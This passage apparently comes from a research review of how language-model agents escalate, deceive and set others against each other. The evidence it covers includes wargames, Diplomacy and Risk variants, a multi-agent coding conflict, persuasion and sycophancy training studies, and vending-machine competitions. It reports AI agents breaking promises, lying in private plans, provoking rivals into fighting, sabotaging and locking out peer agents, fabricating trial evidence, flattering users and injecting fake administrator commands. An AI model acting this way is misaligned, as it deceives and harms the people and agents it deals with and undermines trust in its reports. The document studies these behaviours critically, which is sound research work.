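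Agents started fewer wars when they could send messages, probably because they knew they would be able to talk. What the messages said cannot explain most of the difference, because nearly all wars began in the first round (51 of 52 without messages and 33 of 34 with them), and agents could read each other's messages only from the next round on. Once a pair got through the first round, peace almost always lasted, with or without messages.

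### Nuclear crises between two leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both leaders announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose what they actually did. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for battlefields, in 95% of the games. Each model used them in 64% to 86% of its games. Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95% of games as well, and the 95% in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to these milder steps. The agents reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times a random accident built into the game escalated a lesser step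 by GPT-5.2.

After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No agent chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

The rules explain much of this. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and the bigger the gap between the two actions, the more it gained. A side won the game by gaining enough territory. Nuclear strikes destroyed forces on both sides, but the devastation did not count against the winner. Payne also based the two leaders loosely on the Cold War and described one of them as unpredictable and willing to take risks.

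GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won more often when games had a deadline. On a scale where 450 is the first use of nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out war, its highest step in a typical game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It lost every game against the other models without a deadline, and won 75% of its games with one. Each deadline was part of a particular story, so the story may have contributed, but Chupilkin also found that knowing when a game would end made agents more aggressive. An instigator might exploit this by telling both sides that time is running out. Neither experiment included a third party that could try this, and Payne leaves crises with more than two parties to future work.

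### How two rivals' war can help a third player

Suppose three players, A, B and C, have 10 armies each and compete for a prize worth 90. Each player's chance of winning is its share of all the armies, so each starts with a one-in-three chance. If A and B fight and lose 4 armies each, C has 10 of the remaining 22. Although C didn't fight, its chance of winning rises to 45%, and its expected winnings rise from 30 to about 41. A's and B's chances fall to 27% each.

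C gains because A and B destroy each other's armies. If A instead conquered B without losses and took over its armies, A would have 20 of the 30 armies and C would still have 10, the same share as before, but C would face a single enemy twice its size. C therefore does best if A and B are evenly matched and fight for a long time, so it has a reason to help whichever of them is losing.

In a game that only one player can win, every player stands to gain from fights among the others. Researchers can tell whether agents act on this incentive only by observing how they play.

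### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game about Europe before the First World War, in which seven players negotiate and then reveal their moves all at once. The game has no dice, and a player usually needs an ally's support to defeat an equally strong opponent. The first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Players regularly benefit when their neighbours fight, so the game is a natural place to look for agents that provoke such fights.

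In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had various models play France against six copies of a small model. For four of the models, they used another language model to identify France's promises and check whether its next moves kept them. The four broke between 35% and 51% of their promises on average. The promises they broke most often were those to join an attack or support another player's units (60% to 78%), and they mostly kept promises to stay neutral.

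A player that promises to join an attack and then stays out leaves its ally to fight alone, which is what C would want in the example. But the models may simply have played badly, since between 6% and 14% of their orders in the main tests were invalid. The researchers also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the several automatic judges they compared agreed on only 84% of the messages they checked.

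Duffy and colleagues came closer to the question in a test of persuasion. All six other powers started out considering Turkey an enemy, and the model playing Turkey was told to win them over by a set method, such as reasoning, apologising or lying. Lies improved another power's attitude toward Turkey 11% of the time, while a fake administrator's command hidden in the message did so 31% of the time. The same small model played all the targets, so stronger models may be harder to fool.

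Turkey was trying to make others like it, not to make them dislike each other. The same software could also test the second goal, because it has each power rate its relationship with every other power after each round of talks. Researchers could tell Turkey to turn two friendly powers into enemies and check whether their ratings of each other fell.

In June 2025, the technology publication Every held *AI Diplomacy*, a tournament in which 18 models played seven at a time. Its organiser wrote that the most successful models lied to and betrayed other players, and that OpenAI's o3 schemed and manipulated, while Anthropic's Claude often preferred peace to victory. These are the organiser's impressions, and a player can lie to and betray a rival without setting two rivals against each other.

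### A player who persuades one rival to attack another

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest example of an agent setting others against each other. The researchers designed a four-player war game based on Risk and ran 1,136 games, most with only AI players. Each player has a secret goal of conquering two regions, and the first to succeed wins. Players see only the territories they hold or border. They can make private, non-binding deals and send troops to help an opponent.

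In one game, the agent playing Yellow hid from Blue that their goals conflicted. It allied with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted its help again, and finally turned on it to win.

Yellow gained from a fight it had helped start, as Venice did when it provoked the mainland nobles. O'Neill and colleagues summarise the players' messages and private reasoning instead of quoting them, so readers cannot see the exact wording of any plan. They also chose this game as an illustration, which shows that an agent can gain in this way but not how often this happens.

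The researchers could answer that using the records from the other games. They used a language model to list the deals players made, including promises to attack a particular opponent. They could count how often one player obtained such a promise from another without joining the attack, and how often the attack then took place.

Negotiating with opponents helped agents with ordinary instructions, who won 22.2% of their games when they could negotiate and 12.3% when they could not. Adding one sentence that told agents to use deception when necessary raised the share of negotiations in which they deceived the other player from 21% to 83%, as judged by another model with access to the deceiver's private reasoning. Their win rate rose to 32.7%. The prize was the same throughout, so the instruction caused the extra deception.

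Forty people also played a total of 82 games and won 41.5% of them, compared with 22% for the average agent in the same positions. The people kept 65% of their agreements and the agents kept 70%, a difference small enough to be chance, so breaking deals in this game is not peculiar to language models. The people were much less willing than the agents to promise an opponent troops.

### So Long Sucker

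The mathematician John Nash and three other game theorists designed the game So Long Sucker in 1950. Its four players need alliances to survive, but a player can only win by eventually betraying an ally. In January 2026 an experimenter ran 162 games with four language models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS won 67% of the shortest games, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash won 90% of the longest. Gemini repeatedly offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank", and then kept them.

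Players could write private notes, and in 107 cases these contradicted what the model had told the other players. One model wrote privately that Yellow was weak and that it would ally with Blue, eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue. Publicly, it offered Yellow an alliance. The model planned to join Blue's attack rather than get Blue and Yellow to weaken each other.

When four copies of Gemini played each other, the alliance bank did not appear. The copies agreed to take turns, and each won about a quarter of the 16 games. The rules still rewarded betrayal, so the rules alone cannot explain why Gemini cheated the other models. Gemini may have predicted that its copies would cooperate, or the copies may have been harder to fool.

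### Three agents with incompatible orders

In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different new programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed, and there was no prize for betrayal. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

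Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged each other's work, shut each other out and disguised what they were doing. Some conflicts ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some when the agents agreed to a truce. Others were still unsettled after four hours.

With Mythos 5, the most advanced model in the test, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. In some of these episodes, one copy of the model first won by force, then reversed what it had done and negotiated. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled.

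To reach a truce, agents often apologised, undid the damage, explained that their orders clashed and asked for a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a contest to see which programming language made the program perform best. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The other two accepted the result and abandoned their own orders.

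No outsider gained from these fights. They began because the agents' orders conflicted and each agent misread the others' actions as hostile, which is on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list of causes of conflict. Two AI agents on the dispute platform might quarrel in the same way, even if the agent carrying their messages did nothing to provoke them.

A go-between might have cleared up the misunderstanding with one accurate message about the three orders, or deepened it with a false one. The damage from a false message depends on whether the disputants believe it. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made decisions, such as choosing a route, based on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time however often the source lied, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell as low as 62%. If this carries over to disputes, newer agents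 will be harder to provoke with false reports.

### Rules, roles and prompts

One objection to the war games is that they reward betrayal. Bluffing in poker isn't considered dishonest, and an agent that breaks a promise in Diplomacy is likewise playing the game as designed. The same objection applies to Payne's simulations, where the more extreme action gained ground.

The agents may also have been acting a part. Language models have learned from novels, histories and Cold War strategy, and an agent given the role of a reckless premier may write what such a premier would say. In the tournament that Every ran, DeepSeek's R1 model told an opponent, "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight." The organiser described R1 as leaning into role-play. An agent might write very differently when handling a real customer's complaint.

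The results also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Duffy and colleagues rewrote their Diplomacy instructions to discourage players from leaving units where they were. The share of one model's orders that left units in place fell from 59% to 24%, and another model won nine games out of ten as France instead of three. Because wording can change results this much, a rate of escalation or betrayal from any of these games describes a model together with its prompt.

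The first two objections mostly don't apply to Anthropic's experiment with clashing orders. The agents sabotaged each other while doing an ordinary programming job, with no character to play, and Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real use. The experiment is good evidence that agents can escalate when nobody rewards them for it, but it doesn't show whether agents start fights between others to gain from them.

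There is little evidence of that beyond Yellow's game. Despite the objections, the game is still evidence of ability, because the agent kept up two alliances, talked one ally into attacking the other and gained from the result. Its role and the game's rules may explain why it did this, but it could use the same skills elsewhere if an employer's instructions or a profit target gave it a similar reason.

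Sensitivity to prompts makes this more worrying, because companies write the prompts for the agents they use. One sentence in the prompt quadrupled the rate of deception in Cooperate to Compete. In the games so far, researchers have varied the instructions, the number of players and the time available, but not the reward for other players' losses. They could learn more about Yellow's reasons by letting several players win the same game. Yellow would then have much less to gain from a war between Blue and Green, and researchers could see whether it still tried to start one.

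## 2025 to 2026: language models trained or rated on people's approval

The war-game researchers gave their agents different instructions but did not train them on the results. Companies often collect votes, ratings or purchases and train a model to produce more of whatever people approved of. If people approve of attacks on their opponents, or like being told they are right, a model can learn to attack those opponents and tell people they are right without anyone telling it to stir up conflict.

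### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. Each model has about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models wrote sales pitches for electronics products on Amazon, campaign speeches for US Congress candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The instructions for every task included a requirement to stay true to the source.

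GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters with short biographies, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two messages, reasoning before each one. Every character commented on both messages and picked the one they would buy from, vote for or like.

El and Zou used the choices in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they threw away the losing message and trained the model to reproduce the winner and the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, a method of their own, they also trained the model to predict the 20 comments, so that it could learn what the audience had liked about a message. Both methods reduce the same quantity:

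loss = −log P(winner) − λ × [log P(comment₁) + … + log P(comment₂₀)]

P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text. λ is 0 for rejection fine-tuning and 1 for text feedback. Reducing the loss makes messages like the winners more probable. Whether a message is true and whom it attacks affect the loss only through the audience's choices.

The trained models then competed with the original ones on 1,024 new items per task. The audience preferred the trained model's messages in all twelve combinations of model, method and task, though the share of choices they won ranged from 50.1%, barely more than half, to 57.5%.

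To look for harmful content, El and Zou had a larger model, GPT-4o, answer a yes-or-no question about each message. They called these questions probes. The table gives the percentage of messages in which each probe found a problem:

| Probe | Model | Original | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitch | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
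| Populist language in a speech | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Unsupported figures in a speech | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Unsupported figures in a post | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of harm in a post | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Eighteen of the 20 rates for trained models are higher than the original model's rate. The two exceptions are for Llama's social media posts, which contained fewer unsupported figures after training and were still preferred to the original model's posts. So a model can become more popular with this audience while staying closer to its source.

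### The headline figures

The best-known numbers from the study pair a gain with a harm, as if one were the price of the other. In two of the three tasks, the gain and the harm came from different training runs:

| Task | Reported gain | Run | Reported increase in harm | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 14.0% more misleading pitches | Llama, text feedback |
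| Elections | 4.9% | Llama, text feedback | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populism | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning |
| Social media | 7.5% | Qwen, text feedback | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harm | Qwen, text feedback |

Harm still appears when gains and harms are compared within the same run. The Llama model that gained 4.9 points in elections also used unsupported figures 26.2% more often and populist language 8.5% more often. But the Llama model with the best sales result increased misleading pitches by 5.7%, not 14.0%.

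The increases also started from mostly low rates. After the 188.6% rise in disinformation, about 49 of Qwen's 1,024 posts contained an unsupported figure, up from 17. The probe for disinformation checked only whether a message contained a number missing from the source. It flagged a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, but it would also have flagged a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere.

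### Populism and encouragement of harm

Misleading sales pitches hurt customers but don't set people against each other. The probes for populist language and encouragement of harm come closest to measuring conflict among other people. In one example, Qwen or Llama originally described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". After either method of training on an audience's votes, the model wrote instead about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", which expresses hostility toward an out-group.

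The probe counted charged language such as "take back" or "the system is broken", which doesn't necessarily attack any group. Qwen's 12.5% increase amounts to about 34 more populist speeches in 1,024, and some of those may have been more rousing without being hostile.

The evidence on encouragement of harm is much weaker. The probe looked for posts that encouraged violence, dangerous stunts or lawbreaking, and Qwen's 16.3% increase amounts to about three more posts in 1,024. When El and Zou asked GPT-4o the same question about the original model's posts three times, its answers varied by more than that. People who labelled a sample of 20 posts found ten that encouraged harm, four of which the probe had missed.

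El and Zou repeated the training with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. Populist language increased again, by 14% to 25% in all four combinations of model and training method. Encouragement of harm fell in three of the four. Populist language therefore seems to be a fairly dependable result of this kind of training, unlike encouragement of harm.

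It is less clear whether populist language won the votes. Training changes many things about a speech, and the winning speeches may have been more vivid or better organised as well as more populist. El and Zou could test this by giving the audience pairs of speeches that differ only in the populist phrases. That would show whether the model gained from dividing people. They would also need to ask whether the audience disliked the other side more after reading, since nobody in the experiment reported how they felt about the other side.

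El and Zou checked one result with 38 people, who chose between pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama and one from the version trained with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The check covered only sales, not elections. Real voters know things about candidates that the simulated voters do not, and some real voters dislike populists.

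A company that wanted to train a model on votes might also meet some resistance. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's paid service, OpenAI rejected the election data but accepted the data for sales and social media.

### Rewriting the news to be more engaging

Publishers can face this problem without training a model if they ask an existing one to make an article more engaging. Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, tried this on 13,508 widely shared *New York Times* articles from 2019 to 2021. GPT-4o-mini scored each article from 1 to 10 for polarization (how politically divisive it was) and engagement (how well it would hold a reader's attention). The engagement score is the model's estimate, not a count of clicks or comments.

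Among the original articles, each additional point of engagement was associated with about 1.1 more points of polarization. The association was almost as strong among articles on the same topics, so it is not only because politics is both engaging and polarizing. People rated about 1,000 of the articles and also found the more engaging ones more polarizing, by about 0.7 points per point of engagement.

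The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite every article twice. The average scores were:

| Version | Engagement | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten to be less engaging | 3.10 | 3.09 |
| Original | 7.68 | 5.53 |
| Rewritten to be more engaging | 8.99 | 5.89 |

Making the articles more engaging raised polarization by only about a third of a point on average. Making them dull lowered it by almost two and a half points, perhaps because dull articles have little content of any kind, including polarizing content. Polarization rose more in articles whose engagement rose more, by about 0.56 points for each point of engagement.

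The same model rewrote and scored the articles, so some of the link may reflect what that model treats as engaging writing. The scores also mostly reflect how far an article leaned left, because few *Times* articles lean right. An article can take a strong political position without being hostile to anyone, and the study did not measure how readers felt about their opponents afterwards.

### Rewarding two things at once

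The second half of the study was an attempt to make articles more engaging without making them more divisive. It used multi-objective direct preference optimization, which builds on ordinary direct preference optimization. The ordinary method shows a model pairs of texts and trains it to make the preferred one more likely. If the preferred text is always the more engaging one, this method trains the model only for engagement.

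Cheng and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B and trained it to turn original articles into more engaging versions. They then trained a separate reward model on pairs of articles to learn which level of polarization the publisher preferred. Finally, they trained the writing model on pairs that differed in engagement, with a correction from the polarization reward model. In effect, the writing model maximised a weighted sum of the two rewards:

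total reward = w₁ × engagement reward + w₂ × polarization reward

The publisher chooses the weights, which add up to one. Suppose an editor wants less polarization, so a higher polarization score counts against an article. A calm rewrite scores 8.8 for engagement and 6 for polarization, while a fiery one scores 9 and 8. The fiery version wins if only engagement counts, but the calm version wins once polarization gets a weight above about 9%, because the fiery version is only 0.2 points more engaging and 2 points more polarizing.

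This works only if the model can find a calm version that people want to read. In the study, the model trained on two objectives usually could. It made articles more engaging without significantly increasing polarization, while a model trained on engagement alone increased both. The researchers checked the results with other language models and with human raters. The two-objective model mostly changed features that strongly affected polarization but had less effect on engagement, such as provocative wording and the balance between viewpoints. In experiments on social media feeds, moving hostile posts down similarly reduced engagement only a little.

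A larger weight on polarization did reduce engagement somewhat. The same method lets a publisher increase slant, and in one extension the researchers trained a model to favour left-leaning views. A publisher whose readers enjoy attacks on the other side could use the method to supply those attacks more precisely. The weights determine how much division the model produces, much as the points for comments and angry emojis did at Facebook.

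### Advice for one side of a quarrel

People often consult an AI assistant in the middle of a quarrel with a friend, partner or colleague, whereas a speech or an article reaches people who may never have met their opponents. Many users ask the assistant who is right, and it can question only one of the two people involved.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what happens when an AI assistant takes the user's side. Sycophancy means excessive agreement or flattery, and the researchers were interested in agreement with users' actions as well as their beliefs.

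They started by testing 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. Most of these models are now out of date, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current assistants flatter their users.

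The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict from their past and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. The researchers had instructed the AI either to treat the participant's behaviour as justified or to disapprove of it.

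Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour:

| Experiment | People | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled AI or human | 801 | +43% | −21% |
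| Real past conflict, live conversation | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Each figure compares people who got the flattering reply with those who got the disapproving one. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a difference to either outcome. In their letters to the other person, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. The flattering replies were much less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

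Yet people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in two of the experiments they were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. They often described the flattering AI as "objective" or "fair".

### Why ratings favour the answer that prolongs a quarrel

Many developers train assistants partly on users' ratings. In the live conversations, flattery raised the quality rating by about half a point out of seven and lowered users' willingness to repair the relationship by about the same amount. An assistant trained on such ratings will therefore learn to flatter users, which makes reconciliation less likely.

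It does not have to want the quarrel to continue. The flattery affects the rating and the quarrel separately:

answer → user feels in the right → higher rating

answer → user feels in the right → no apology

The missing apology does not affect the rating, so the assistant has no control incentive over the quarrel. The assistant would still flatter the user if an outside event guaranteed that the two people would make up, so the continuing quarrel is a side effect under Ward and colleagues' test. But the assistant has an indirect stake in conflict, because its ratings are higher in the cases where its answers keep people apart. The other person in the quarrel suffers much of the harm and never rates the answer.

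If a company also rewards the assistant for return visits, the assistant has a direct stake in users' quarrels continuing. A user who has not made up with a friend still has something to talk about, so the missing apology could lead to another conversation and more reward. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return with similar questions, but did not test whether people with unresolved quarrels came back more often.

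A developer could weaken the indirect stake by changing who rates the answer, or when. Suppose a user who has quarreled with a friend would rate a flattering answer 6 out of 7 and a frank one 5.5, while the friend would rate them 3 and 5. The flattering answer has the higher rating from the user, but the frank one has the higher average, 5.25 to 4.5. The friend's rating would be hard to get, because the friend usually does not know the conversation took place and most users would not want to share it. It would be easier to ask the same user for a rating a month later, though some users would have lost the friend by then and still feel that the advice had been right.

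Cheng and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to flatter people and measured the effect. They did not train a model on ratings, so their experiments do not show how much of the flattery in ordinary assistants comes from ratings. They think training on users' satisfaction has probably already made assistants more flattering. El and Zou trained models on approval but did not measure how those models affected anyone's relationships. Nobody has yet trained an assistant on the ratings of people in a quarrel and then followed both sides.

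### Replications and critics

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported the experiment on tone and the live conversations in a preprint with the same title. They later added the experiment on AI and human labels, which used the same disputes and found a similar effect. Independent researchers have not yet published a direct replication of the effect on repairing relationships.

The most serious limitation is that the study compared an AI that approved of what people had done with one that disapproved, and included no neutral AI. Some or all of the difference could therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The researchers had considered a neutral condition, but found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

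Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did compare a flattering AI with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Two members of the team had also been on the earlier one. They made the neutral AI by having a second model remove any approving language from the first model's replies. In one experiment, 1,099 people discussed conflicts with one AI or the other. Those who talked to the flattering AI did not blame the other person more, and were no worse at seeing that person's point of view.

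This result counts against the idea that flattery turns users against the people they quarrel with. It does not directly contradict the earlier finding, because someone can feel more in the right, and less inclined to apologise, without blaming the other person more. But it does make it more likely that disapproving replies accounted for part of the earlier effect. An experiment that compared flattering, neutral and disapproving replies, and also measured willingness to apologise, would show how much.

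Ibrahim and colleagues found stronger evidence that people like flattery. When 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without knowing which was which, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who used the flattering AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social life than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent as much time with other people.

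Companies and lawmakers have considered warning users about flattery. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this with 2,610 people, who all talked to a flattering AI about a real conflict. A banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust in it and their desire to use it again. It had no reliable effect on how right they felt or on their willingness to repair the relationship. A banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI changed nothing. A warning label may therefore slightly reduce what a company gains from flattery, but it does little for the other person in the conflict.

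Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a different objection in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng agreed that flattery is "a predictable by-product of reinforcement signals derived from user preference", but questioned the study's comparison of AI with people. The human answers came largely from strangers and advice columnists, and Meng argued that friends flatter each other too (quoted in Simanaitis 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the researchers replied that neutral outsiders are a reasonable standard because people often treat an AI as one, but accepted that a comparison with close friends might turn out differently. This dispute is about how much more AI flatters than people do, and has no bearing on how flattery affects a quarrel.

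In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues object more generally that researchers label answers as sycophantic without finding out how people perceive them. This objection applies to the test of 11 models, where another language model labelled the answers, but less to the experiments. In the three-week trial, for example, participants rated how much their AI had validated and challenged them.

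### Training a model to persuade

Ratings measure whether people liked an answer, but a company may care more about whether it changed someone's mind, for example in sales or negotiation. In October 2026, Wei, Desai and colleagues trained models to change people's minds, then compared ways of keeping the models honest (*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*).

Their models played the prosecutor in criminal trials held at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Another language model played the juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to argue, and after each turn the juror gave the probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror started at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%. Apart from a small bonus for using the correct format, the prosecutor's reward was

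reward = juror's final belief − juror's initial belief

Lies are easy to catch in this setting because any evidence the prosecutor presents is either on the list or invented. Wei and colleagues also used a language model to check each argument for 42 strategies, 11 of which they counted as misaligned. Some of these distort the facts, for example by inventing evidence, and others coerce the juror, for example by making threats or pretending to have official authority.

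After 100 training steps, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each moved a stubborn juror by 86 percentage points, up from 49 and 37 before training. The number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. For example, in the trial of two men accused of stealing a sailor's clothes, the trained prosecutor told the juror about a handwritten note and surveillance footage from a pub. The models also invented more claims when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained to do.

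Logical argument was associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, as were fabrication and misrepresentation. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest methods, so training reinforced whichever the model found first. Not all of the fabrication was deliberate. As training went on, a model became worse at telling whether its own claims were in the evidence, and it did worse still when asked in the middle of a trial.

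### Guidance, demonstrations and penalties

Wei and colleagues first tried defining all 42 strategies in the prompt and forbidding the 11 misaligned ones. Before any persuasion training, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per trial by 6% for Qwen3-4B and 14% for Qwen3-8B. The effect faded once they rewarded the models for changing the juror's mind. Some models correctly listed the forbidden strategies in their reasoning and then used them anyway.

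The researchers next tried training the models on demonstrations before the persuasion training. These were 614 trials in which a prosecutor had used no misaligned strategy. Demonstrations written by the models themselves initially reduced misaligned strategies by 19% and 27%. Those from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model, reduced them by 45% in the smaller model but only 16% in the larger one. These effects faded too, although models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat more honest than the others.

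Penalties changed the reward itself. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each misaligned strategy that a prosecutor used in a trial, and trained for 200 steps:

| Penalties combined with | Change in misaligned strategies (4B / 8B) | Change in persuasion (4B / 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | −56.7% / −55.3% | +27.3% / +26.0% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | −72.1% / −60.5% | +31.0% / +48.5% |

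The full combination did best on both counts, and brought the two small models to a balance of honesty and persuasion similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Even so, it improved persuasion less than training without guidance or penalties, which had raised it by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. Demonstrations by the models themselves added almost nothing once there were penalties. Demonstrations from a model that was better at honest persuasion did help, probably because they gave the small models an effective alternative to cheating.

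Wei and colleagues tested penalties and demonstrations only with guidance in the prompt, so it is unknown how well either works alone. When they trained the models to recognise invented evidence, without penalties, the models became almost perfect at recognising it but used misaligned strategies about as often as before.

With a penalty of 0.3, a forbidden strategy is worthwhile only if it raises the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. The penalty worked partly because the checking model examined every trial. With only occasional checks, as on the dispute platform, it would have to be much larger. It also applied only once per strategy, so a prosecutor that had invented one piece of evidence could invent five more without further penalty. That may be one reason penalties reduced coercion more than distortion.

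The same remedies could in principle apply to a model trained on votes or ratings, but the list of forbidden strategies would have to change. Wei and colleagues' list allows appeals to "guilt, fear or anger" and doesn't include setting people against each other. The model would receive no penalty for a campaign speech that used only true statements to make voters furious with the other party. If hostility were added to the list, a checking model would have to recognise it reliably in a speech or personal advice, without a numbered list of evidence to compare the text with.

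## 2026: agents that run businesses, post for upvotes and trade on events

In the experiments on persuasion and flattery, each model dealt with one person or one audience at a time. An agent that runs a business deals with suppliers, customers and competitors who also deal with one another, so it has more quarrels to gain from and more ways to start them. By 2026 researchers could watch agents run businesses for a simulated year, and some agents had begun to run them with real money. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents invent businesses and compete to make the most profit, and one of these businesses, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503.

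### Vending machines on one street

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, also runs Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which several agents each manage a vending machine at the same location for a year. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Each agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, and drops out after ten days in a row without paying. It orders stock from suppliers, sets its prices, and can see its competitors' prices and stock. It can also send competitors money, goods and private emails. Its score is its own profit.

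In a July 2026 round, the agents were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They knew their competitors were AI models, but each wrote under a human name. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) retells TechCrunch's account of one pricing agreement. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell them for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, and Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it would not report Sol, because this was competition and not fraud. Opus then matched the price, and Sol asked the simulation's management to fine or disqualify Opus. Management gave every complaint the same noncommittal answer and never intervened.

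To see who gains from such a fight, suppose that shoppers buy 90 bottles a day from whichever machine is cheapest, and split evenly between machines with the same price. The daily profits are:

| Prices | Sol | Opus | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 | $19.50 |
| Sol at $2.14, the others at $2.15 | $57.60 | $0 | $0 |
| Sol and Opus at $2.14, Kimi at $2.15 | $28.80 | $28.80 | $0 |

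When its two competitors fight a price war, Kimi loses everything unless it joins in, so its stake in the war is negative. The shoppers benefit, like the buying public in Simmel's essay. In the games that Li and colleagues studied, twelve models earned an average of $1,447 against competitors and $3,076 when they ran a machine alone. An agent in the Arena therefore usually has little reason to start a price war between two others.

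The exceptions are an agent that expects the war to bankrupt a competitor and one that sells stock to both sides. The agent's goal also matters, because a competitor's losses in themselves benefit an agent that wants to finish first but not one that only wants profit.

### Truces, cartels and false quotes

Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These counts are hard to compare without knowing how many truces each model made. After ending one deal with Kimi, Opus said nothing about it for a week while both of Kimi's competitors undercut it, TechFeed reports.

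A truce in this game is usually an agreement among sellers to keep prices high. Breaking one hurts the other sellers but helps their customers, so an agent that behaves badly towards its competitors may benefit the public.

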